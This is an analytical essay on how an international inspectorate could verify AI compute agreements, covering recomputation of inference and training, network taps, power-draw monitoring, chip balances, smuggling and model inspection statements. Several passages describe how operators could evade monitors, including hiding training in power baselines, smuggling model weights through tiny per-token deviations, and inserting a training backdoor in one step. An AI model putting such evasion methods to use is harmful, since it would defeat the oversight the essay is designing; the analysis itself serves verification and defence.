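| Recomputing random portions | The sampled results came from the declared model, data and code | Models, training data, users' messages | Prototyped |
| Monitoring network traffic | The operator's records match what entered and left the data centre | Any traffic that inspectors ask to check | Proposed |
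| Measuring power | The chips' activity resembled the declared work | Possibly the design of the model | Prototyped on single chips |
| Records made by the chips | The chips ran the software that the operator declared | Depends on what the chips record | Some security features deployed, their use for verification proposed |

### Recomputing inference

To check a declared computation, inspectors could pick some of the operator's records at random, repeat the recorded computations on hardware they trust, and compare the results. Rounding used to be an obstacle because, when the results differed in the last digits, nobody could tell harmless rounding from a secret change by the operator.

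Cankaya showed that for inference, inspectors usually don't have to tolerate any difference in the results. He ran standard, unmodified software on rented NVIDIA chips, and repeated runs matched exactly as long as he kept the same chip type, software versions, model, number format, division of work among the chips, and number of requests processed together. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in an order that varied from run to run. He also wrote a program that predicts the results on an ordinary processor. In tests on a small model with 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), its predictions matched all 71 million values he compared in the most complicated part.

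An operator would therefore have to record little beyond its ordinary data, mainly the number of requests in each batch. If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors who recomputed 3,200 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would be about 27%. Cankaya estimates that recomputing the 3,200 records would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models, handles in a day.

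### Recomputing training

Training is harder to check. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two training runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models, so inspectors can't treat any one model as the correct result. But if the operator commits to a starting state and a sequence of data, inspectors can repeat a few steps from there and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

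Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed even those differences in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters for about a month on 48 H100 chips, using software that fixes the order of every addition and of all the training data. The company published the data, regular snapshots of the model and a hash for every step. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters that data. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and compare the hash.

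This precision made the training about five times slower than with optimised standard software, which would be a heavy burden on a company racing its competitors. The model is also tiny by current standards, and Gensyn published everything, so it had no secrets to protect.

The run had roughly 85,000 steps. If the operator had falsified 1% of them, inspectors who replayed 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few pieces of data can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If those were all in one step, the inspectors would have about a 0.4% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore support the statement that a training run was broadly as declared, but not that nobody tampered with it.

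Recomputation exposes the most secrets, because whoever repeats the work needs the model and the data. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list such centres among the things that still need to be built.

A correct recomputation also does not show what else the chips did. Scher and Thiergart therefore make it part of compute accounting, in which the operator registers all the work its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

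### Monitoring network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stored the traffic itself. The inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, the hash would no longer match.

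Optical splitters would give the operator and the inspectors each a copy of the relevant signals, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. The operator could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that the operator had not altered the hashes.

The device would monitor only what crosses the boundary. It is meant to stop an operator from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, but the operator could still do so if inspectors tolerate small differences when they recompute a model's answers. The operator can then hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at a time. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model of one terabyte in under three days. Exact recomputation could largely prevent this, so the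 network device would work best together with Cankaya's method.

Nobody has yet tested the full device. Its designers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They also assume the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave, so inspectors would have to search the building for hidden radio links and other connections.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors could require that groups of, say, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only very slow ones to the outside. Text answers would fit through the slow connections, but the data that chips exchange during a large training run would not. Inspectors could then conclude that a group of chips could not efficiently take part in such a run, without learning what the chips were used for.

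### Measuring power

A chip's power use changes with its work, and inspectors can measure it with their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip did training and inference with 17 AI models and while it did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out because the chip regularly pauses its heaviest calculations to update the model.

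Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. After they trained the software on other disguises, it detected at least 99% of the samples for three of the four. For the fourth, which mixes small updates into a stream of inference, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that flags the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

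Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. He recorded a chip's supply current during the declared work and flagged anything different, so he did not have to guess how an operator might cheat. In a test on one H200, his monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at that rate, 100,000 individually monitored chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour.

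An operator can defeat this method by adding hidden training to the recordings of declared work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no additional alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording themselves and regularly test the monitor with training they had hidden on purpose. Kimpson also stresses that an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

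These experiments used one chip at a time, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers monitoring at the power meter of a whole data centre, but only in simulation. With the most effective disguise, training went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much work the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Leaving aside fans and other overheads, the energy budget allows hidden work of up to

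h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃

as a share of the machine's capacity. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. If declared work takes up half the capacity at 1 to 1.3 units of energy per operation, and hidden work needs 0.5 units, the operator can hide work equal to 30% of capacity.

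From measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst case of 116% for hidden work. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format in which the chip runs twice as fast. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other strict conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%, which is still the work of 5,900 chips in a stock of 100,000.

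Power measurements do not expose models or data directly, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and even the parameters of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, so inspectors might be able to use a slower instrument that reveals less.

### Records made by the chips

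Baker and colleagues think that records made inside the chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error. A chip could start only with approved software and keep a protected log of its work for confidential analysis. Some chips already have such security features because customers want to protect their data from the companies that run the data centres.

An international agreement would require much more of them. A cloud customer trusts the chip's manufacturer, but a government may suspect that a rival's industry built a backdoor into the chip. The operator also has the chip in its own building and can try to open it. States might have to replace chips they could not make secure enough. In 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant measuring circuits and trustworthy monitoring software needed for such records "do not yet exist".

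Scher and Thiergart hoped to avoid replacing existing chips by attaching a secure processor to them, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Baker and colleagues agree that some external devices could fit existing chips, but expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

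### What is ready now?

If a state gave inspectors full access today, they could report that the chips they sampled were present, matched the list and behaved like the declared type. They could also report how many chips would have to be missing for the sample to probably reveal it. With cameras and records of every movement, they could report whether they had found any sign that chips had left since the last visit. This would require staff, instruments and an agreement, but no new technology.

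With more engineering, an inspectorate could state that sampled inference records were accurate. The computation itself works, but someone would have to build data centres that both sides trust and test the method on the largest models. A similar statement about training would also require companies to make their training repeatable at an acceptable cost. An inspectorate cannot yet base a statement on power measurements, because nobody has tested them on thousands of real chips against an operator who adapts to the monitor.

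The reports from 2024 and 2025 differ less on readiness than they seem to. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that "credible mechanisms already exist", while Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of approaches still need years of research. But Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, especially changes to hardware, are not ready for use. They also took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so their optimism is not independent evidence.

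Scher and Thiergart disagree more substantially with Baker and colleagues about what inspectors could do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that states could introduce these programmes quickly, but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues also expect that operators could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart's confidence in access seems justified for counting chips, but less so for checking their use, because an inspector who walks through the building can see that the chips are running but not what they are computing.

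## Could an AI inspectorate conclude that no large AI capacity is undeclared?

Counting chips and checking what they compute both start from a declared building. To report that a declaration is complete, an inspectorate would have to rule out two further possibilities, which Baker and colleagues treat separately. The state might be doing large amounts of undeclared work in its declared data centres, or it might have undeclared data centres or large, scattered collections of undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of AI chips running for several months, so a few servers in a university basement would not count.

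### Undeclared work in declared data centres

If the work takes place in a declared data centre, inspectors at least know where to look. They can use compute accounting to check whether enough chip-hours are left over for a violation, but the same percentage error can hide more computing at a larger site. Under Kimpson and colleagues' strictest conditions, an operator could still hide 5.9% of capacity. That is the work of 590 chips at a site with 10,000 chips, but 5,900 at a site with 100,000, which would count as large-scale use.

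Inspectors can make up for a weak test by repeating it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives detection rates for 300-second periods, using an alarm that goes off in 1% of periods when nobody is training a model. In the simulations, even the training that was hardest to detect set off the alarm several times as often. If training set off the alarm in 3% of periods, three months of monitoring (about 26,000 periods) would produce about 780 alarms instead of the expected 260, far too many to be chance. Large training runs take weeks or months, so inspectors would probably have enough time. But they would have to know the normal alarm rate, because a new and legal kind of work that also set off the alarm in 3% of periods would produce the same count.

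One state can also use chips that another state has declared. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the AI industry. An inspectorate that only counted chips would find all the rented chips where they were declared. The news site 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. To find out, inspectors would need customer records, which the country hosting the chips would have to provide.

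### How many hidden chips would matter?

Before inspectors can look for undeclared data centres, they need a goal quantity for hidden chips. That quantity depends on what the agreement forbids, and proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four that set a strict limit on the number of operations in a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

An H100 chip carries out very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching the lowest limit in 100 days would take about 290 such chips, and reaching the highest would take about 290,000. The limit of 10²⁵ operations that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would take about 2,900. A state willing to wait a year would need just over a quarter as many chips in each case. An inspectorate with the same staff and instruments might therefore be able to rule out violations of one treaty but not of another.

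The goal quantity also shrinks over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a capability that takes 5,000 chips today would take about 625 in two years, or between about 180 and 1,500 given the range of halving times. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same figure of 8 kg for plutonium for decades.

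Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise the limit regularly. The panel would lower it whenever tests showed that a model had reached a known level of performance with less computing power. This would keep the limit relevant, but each revision would make the inspectorate's earlier work less useful. For example, a search that ruled out hidden sites of 5,000 chips would give no evidence about sites of 625.

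An inspectorate has a much better chance of detecting a state that is secretly trying to build the world's most advanced model than one that is secretly copying last year's best. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, notes that the computing power used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. A state trying to overtake everyone else would therefore need more and more chips, while one copying an older model would need fewer.

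### A balance of chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so there may not be a single large building to find. Inspectors could compare the number of chips produced with the number declared, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

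Suppose that manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips, with a standard error of 3%, and that states have declared 980,000, with a standard error of 1%. The errors are 30,000 and 9,800 chips, and the error of the difference is

√(30,000² + 9,800²) ≈ 31,600 chips.

The gap of 20,000 is well within that error. Even if states had declared every chip, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Under the 3.3-standard-deviation rule used for plutonium, inspectors could reliably detect only gaps of about 104,000 or more.

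Counting the declared chips more carefully would hardly help. Even a perfect count would lower the limit only to about 99,000, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the production figure. To detect 5,000 missing chips reliably, inspectors would have to reduce the combined error to about 1,500, or 0.15% of production.

That would be hopeless at a large plutonium plant, but may be possible for chips. An outsider who estimates production from a company's revenue could plausibly be off by 3%, but the manufacturer can list every chip by serial number. If inspectors had that list, they could match it against the declarations, and each unmatched number would identify a particular chip that somebody had to produce or account for. Operators would say they had scrapped some of these chips, so inspectors would also need proof of destruction.

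A matched list would set an upper limit on hidden capacity. If only 3,000 serial numbers remained unexplained worldwide, nobody could have a secret site with 5,000 chips from the listed manufacturers, and inspectors would know this without searching any buildings. They can't set such a limit for uranium, because a state can mine its own.

At present the limit would be far too high. *How to Catch a GPU* takes its figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The paper guesses that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million, which is still enough for 200 sites of 5,000 chips. Tracing chips to an owner also doesn't show where they are. Epoch has looked only for large data centres,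 and those it has located and mapped hold only about 15% of all the chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its scenario *Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China, and *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 blog post, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find the giant data centres directly and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch has no power to demand such records, so its lower figures are compatible with this estimate. But the estimate comes from a scenario, and nobody has tested it. Even if it is right, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips.

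### What chip smuggling reveals about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence of how well such chips can be tracked. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Because much smuggling is never discovered, Epoch estimates the true total at about 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

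Epoch estimated this total in two ways. Known diversions outside China suggested about 530,000, and the number and sales of resellers inside China suggested about 700,000. The closeness of the two figures is encouraging, though some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence. The lower figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch assumed 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range implies that between 1.25 and ten chips were diverted for each one that investigators know about. Listner and colleagues had proposed borrowing a detection rate in much the same way for secret nuclear plants, and the rate is no easier to check for smuggled chips.

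Other estimates add little independent support. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch based part of its model on that work. CNAS (2025) also cites a Chinese start-up founder's 2024 guess that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

The known smuggling cases vary widely in size. Fortune (2026) reports that American prosecutors announced the arrest in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of organising a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty. By Epoch's count, this case accounts for about half of all the computing power that smugglers allegedly diverted. Customs and procurement records have revealed much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American research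 group, identified 50 shipments that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Such records can lead inspectors to a particular company, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many chips are missing.

One case in Epoch's list is in effect a chip balance. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but that NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is much too large to be a counting error. It does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

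Inspectors could easily overlook smuggled chips if they calculated a separate balance for each country. By Epoch's figures, China had bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally. If it declared that amount, its declaration would match the official sales figures but omit the smuggled chips, which made up a third of the country's computing power. The shortfall would appear in the countries to which the manufacturers had sold those chips. Inspectors would need a worldwide balance to find it, and if that balance had an error of 3%, they would detect a 3% loss only about one time in four.

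The smugglers broke American export rules, not an AI agreement. If China joined an agreement, it could declare the smuggled chips. Smuggling is therefore evidence of how many chips can get past today's export controls, but not of how many a state would leave out of a declaration. Those controls also lack the registry Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, which would track each chip from the factory to its rack.

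### What can a search reveal?

Inspectors would have to use other means to look for whatever the balance leaves unexplained. They can use satellite images without the state's permission, and these work well for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site may fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs a cooling plant normally found at a far larger building. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

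This is the best published figure for the smallest detectable site, but it comes from a single study of data centres that nobody had tried to hide. The paper concludes that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide them, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Satellite images can also help check what companies and governments say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with published information about them, and found that activity on the ground did not always match the announcements. The study concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone. If images showed that a building was ready for chips six months before the state declared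 it, an inspectorate could ask the state to explain the delay.

Electricity records can point to sites whose demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. Obtaining them requires the power companies' cooperation, and other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. An inspectorate could visit them all, since the IAEA carries out almost 3,000 verifications a year. Above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, excluding buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres. Epoch also cautions that the many sites below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to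 appear in news reports or databases, could together hold a significant share of AI computing power.

Insiders could reveal a site of any size, but a small project has fewer of them. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. The real chances are probably lower, because a state would choose people it trusts. Foreign intelligence services can combine informants with intercepted messages and stolen documents, and they need no treaty to do so. But Baker and colleagues point out that other parties would find it hard to check what these services report. Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would have trouble judging tips from a government that has its own reasons for supplying them.

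If a state spread its chips over many small sites, satellites would be of little use, but inspectors would have more sites to find. If there were 20 sites and inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each one, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, which may lead them to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument. The institute has drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI development, under which the United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious sites. It expects that evidence from one site could expose the whole network, and that this and other methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret. MIRI may be right, but the argument depends on inspectors having a reasonable chance of finding the first site, and its general assurance does not show that they would.

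### How chips differ from nuclear material

Some of these differences favour the AI inspectorate and others the IAEA.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries can mine uranium | TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need |
| Counting | Bulk material has to be measured, with errors | Chips are whole items with serial numbers |
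| Electricity | A centrifuge plant needs fairly little | 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts |
| Traces | Particles can show what people did in a building years ago | An empty hall shows little about what the chips there computed |
| Product | Material that inspectors seize is gone | A state can keep copies of a finished model |
| Use from abroad | A state needs the material itself | A state can rent chips in another country |
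| Old stocks | Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years | Chips wear out and newer ones overtake them |
| Goal quantity | Fixed by the physics of a bomb | Falls as training methods improve |

Concentrated supply is probably the inspectorate's greatest advantage. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, secret factories for the most advanced chips are infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If governments could not track new chips reliably, they could stop production altogether, which they could hardly do with uranium mining. But Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures chips there. For these chips, the inspectorate would depend on production records from companies in one of the states it was checking.

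Because models can be copied, the timing of an inspection matters a great deal. Inspectors who discover hidden plutonium before the state has made it into a weapon can prevent the weapon, but if they discover a secret data centre a week after a training run has ended, the state may already have copies of the model elsewhere. Without anything like environmental sampling, they may not even be able to tell that the run took place.

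How much time inspectors would have is disputed. For plutonium metal, the IAEA assumes 7 to 10 days. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state which hid 1.5% of existing chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them. Yearly searches that each had only a 20% chance of finding the project would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years, if the searches were independent. But the ten-year figure depends on the group's own forecasts of AI progress and applies only to a decisive advantage. A state could break a limit on training runs, or train a model that is dangerous in other ways, much sooner.

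### The case that a completeness finding is possible

Supporters can argue that an inspectorate would only have to show that no undeclared site above a certain size exists, not find every chip. If the threshold were 100,000 H100s, a hidden site would need about 100 megawatts of power, a large cooling plant, many workers and 100,000 serial-numbered chips diverted from a handful of manufacturers. The state would have to keep all of this secret for months. Different people would look for each sign using different instruments, so a mistake in the sales records would not make the satellite images less reliable.

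The task would become easier after the agreement took effect. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, only chips made before the agreement could be hidden, and these would age. If the world's declared computing power doubled every year, a hidden stock that began at 3% of the total would fall below 0.4% after three years.

Supporters can also cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which concludes that verifying rules for AI in data centres "appears to be possible within a few years" given a serious effort. But the scheme it describes relies on special devices installed in data centres and a shared, trusted data centre for analysing the results. It would help much more with undeclared work at known sites than with undeclared sites.

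### The case that it is not

Sceptics can reply that the agreement would begin with perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, and that later tracking would not find them. A threshold of 100,000 chips in one building would miss a state that spread that number across 20 buildings. It would also miss most of what the stricter proposals forbid, since a run of 10²⁵ operations takes only about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because satellite evidence becomes unreliable below about 10,000 chips.

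Nobody has measured the chance of finding a hidden data centre. The available figures come from a test on sites that were not hidden, an analogy with tax evasion and a scenario. Some of the most sceptical evidence comes from people who want AI agreements to succeed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the threshold falls. Raymond Koopmanschap, who co-wrote it, had earlier worked with Al Ramiah on a plan for a worldwide pause on dangerous training.

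### Where the two cases differ

Much of the disagreement is about records of past sales. If manufacturers and their customers can account for nearly every chip made before the agreement, the upper limit on hidden capacity could fall from about a million chips to a level that rules out large secret projects. It could not fall that far if a few hundred thousand chips remained untraced. Auditors could find out how many are untraced before any treaty took effect, at least for companies that gave them access to their records. This would be harder for chips made in China, where foreign inspectors would have to decide whether the production records were complete.

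The two sides also make different assumptions about how well scattered sites can work together. If a training run still needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, inspectors can concentrate on large buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect that training runs will not need this, and that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. This is an engineering question, and the answer may change while an agreement is in force.

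Finally, they disagree about whether a hidden stock matters in proportion to everyone else's computing power or for what it can do by itself. In the case of 3% falling to 0.4%, the hidden project keeps dropping further behind. But if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, and the project learns of the new methods, then after three years the same chips could do what would have taken about 23 times as many at the start. The first calculation can reassure a government that mainly fears being overtaken by a rival. A government that fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, has to use the second, so a finding that no large site is undeclared would reassure it less every year.

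## What statements could an AI inspectorate responsibly issue?

An AI inspectorate that cannot rule out every hidden site can still report what it checked and what it found. Governments should agree on the wording in advance. If inspectors had to choose new wording for each finding, the inspected state would press them to soften it, and its rivals might read an open question as an accusation, as happened with Iraq in 2003.

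The six statements below are a new proposal that adapts the IAEA's conclusions and auditors' opinions to chips, and no government has adopted them. The nearest existing scale is for audits of AI companies. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for such audits. At the highest level, auditors inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of hardware to destruction and watch continuously for active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An inspectorate could use both the scale and the six statements, because the scale grades how thorough an audit is, while the statements differ in subject.

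### Six model statements

In these examples, State X's treaty requires inspectors to look for hidden sites with 5,000 or more chips.

1. State X sent its declaration on 15 January. It contains every required part, and its figures agree with one another. We have not yet compared it with other evidence.
2. From 3 to 7 March we checked the chips at sites A and B and found them as declared. If 1,000 or more of the 50,000 chips there had been missing or false, our sample would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.
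3. We repeated a random sample of the work recorded at sites A and B from January to March, and the results matched the records. If one record in 1,000 had been false, we would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one.
4. From January to March we searched for undeclared sites with 5,000 or more chips, using the methods listed in the annex. We found no indication of one.
5. We conclude that State X declared all its sites with 5,000 or more chips from January to March.
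6. We can draw no conclusion about site C, because State X refused us entry on 5 March. We have not found that anything is missing there.

| Statement | Access and evidence required | Period covered | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration received | The declaration itself | The date that the declaration describes | An omission or contradiction in the declaration |
| 2. Holdings confirmed | Entry to the sites, a random choice of chips, a reliable test for dummies | The days of the visit, or longer if cameras and movement records have no gaps | Evidence of dummies, borrowed chips or a faulty test |
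| 3. Uses consistent | Complete records and a trusted place to repeat the work | The months that the records cover | False records, or work that the operator left out of them |
| 4. No indication of undeclared compute | Sales and customs records, satellite images, electricity data, tips, visits to suspicious buildings | The months of the search | A credible sign of a hidden site that nobody can explain |
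| 5. All compute above the size declared | Confirmed holdings at every declared site, a clean search, and a chip balance that leaves too few missing chips for a hidden site | The same months | The loss of any of this evidence |
| 6. No conclusion | A record of what inspectors asked for and what prevented it | Until inspectors complete the missing check | Completion of the check |

The numbers do not rank the statements. A state can receive the second statement for one site and the sixth for another. If inspectors discover a hidden data centre, they should simply report the facts.

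Not every treaty would need all six statements. Baker and colleagues point out that for a limit on how many chips a state may own, it is enough to collect declarations and verify that nothing large is undeclared. A state that declares chips it does not have only uses up its own allowance. If a rule requires companies to run the AI model they claim to run, the inspectorate needs the third statement but does not have to search for hidden sites.

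### The size and the period

The fourth and fifth statements may use a different size from the one at which states must declare their chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, requires states to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. According to the commentary, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably relatively easy to find, the difficulty at 1,000 is unclear, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. A state could therefore break the treaty by hiding 500 chips, and the inspectorate could still truthfully issue the fourth statement at a size of 5,000. The statement has to name its size so that nobody takes it to mean that the state has declared everything.

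Lowering the size to match the duty would be intrusive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 powerful gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. Inspectors would have to track ordinary consumers to rule out groups of chips that small.

A yearly statement would often come too late. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. The draft treaty requires states to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could also issue statements every 90 days, though some runs would still finish between two of them. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its speed. They add that faster checking eventually stops helping, because governments need days to decide how to respond to a finding.

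### From "no indication" to "all declared"

The IAEA concludes that all material is in peaceful use directly from finding no indication otherwise. An AI inspectorate should require more evidence, because it can also use manufacturers' serial numbers to count missing chips. If too few are missing to fill a hidden site, both the count and the search support the fifth statement.

The inspectorate could not make that statement today, because perhaps a million chips are untraced. It could make the fourth statement once it had carried out a search, but its value would depend on how often such a search finds a hidden site.

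Governments could directly measure how often a search team finds undeclared data centres. A volunteer state could leave ten real data centres off the list it gives the team, and a referee could count how many the team finds. If the team found eight, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 97%, so the test would need many more sites. The volunteer's data centres would also be easier to find than ones a government had built in secret. The result would still be better evidence than an analogy with tax evasion.

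### A state with three declared data centres

Suppose a state called Arden declares 60,000 chips: 30,000 at site A, 20,000 at site B and 10,000 at site C. Inspectors pick 150 chips at random from the lists for A and B, and all of them are present and genuine. They also rerun 3,200 randomly chosen inferences from the two sites' records, and all match. Guards turn the inspectors away at site C.

A foreign manufacturer's records show that it sold 6,000 chips to a trading company in Arden in January. No state's declaration lists their serial numbers. The trading company says it resold the chips to a customer abroad, but it has no papers to prove this.

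| Statement | Result for Arden |
|---|---|
| 1. Declaration received | Stands, because the figures in the declaration agree with one another |
| 2. Holdings confirmed | Stands for sites A and B |
| 3. Uses consistent | Stands for the inference records from sites A and B |
| 4. No indication of undeclared compute | Withheld, because the 6,000 missing chips, or the 10,000 listed at site C, could fill a hidden site above the agreed size |
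| 5. All compute above the size declared | Withheld, because of the shipment and the refused visit |
| 6. No conclusion | Issued for site C, and for undeclared sites in Arden |

The first statement is defensible only because it does not take outside evidence into account, so its wording includes the warning that inspectors have not yet compared the declaration with anything else. Once they have, the inspectorate should publish the first statement only alongside the others.

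The refused visit also weakens the evidence about undeclared sites. If Arden has moved the 10,000 chips from site C to a secret building, that building is an undeclared data centre, even though every chip in it is on Arden's list. The open questions therefore concern 16,000 chips. A hostile government could easily misreport this as "Arden is hiding 16,000 chips", much as two governments presented Iraq's unaccounted-for bombs as bombs it still had. The inspectorate should report the 10,000 and the other 6,000 separately, give the cause of each figure, and repeat that it has not established where the chips are.

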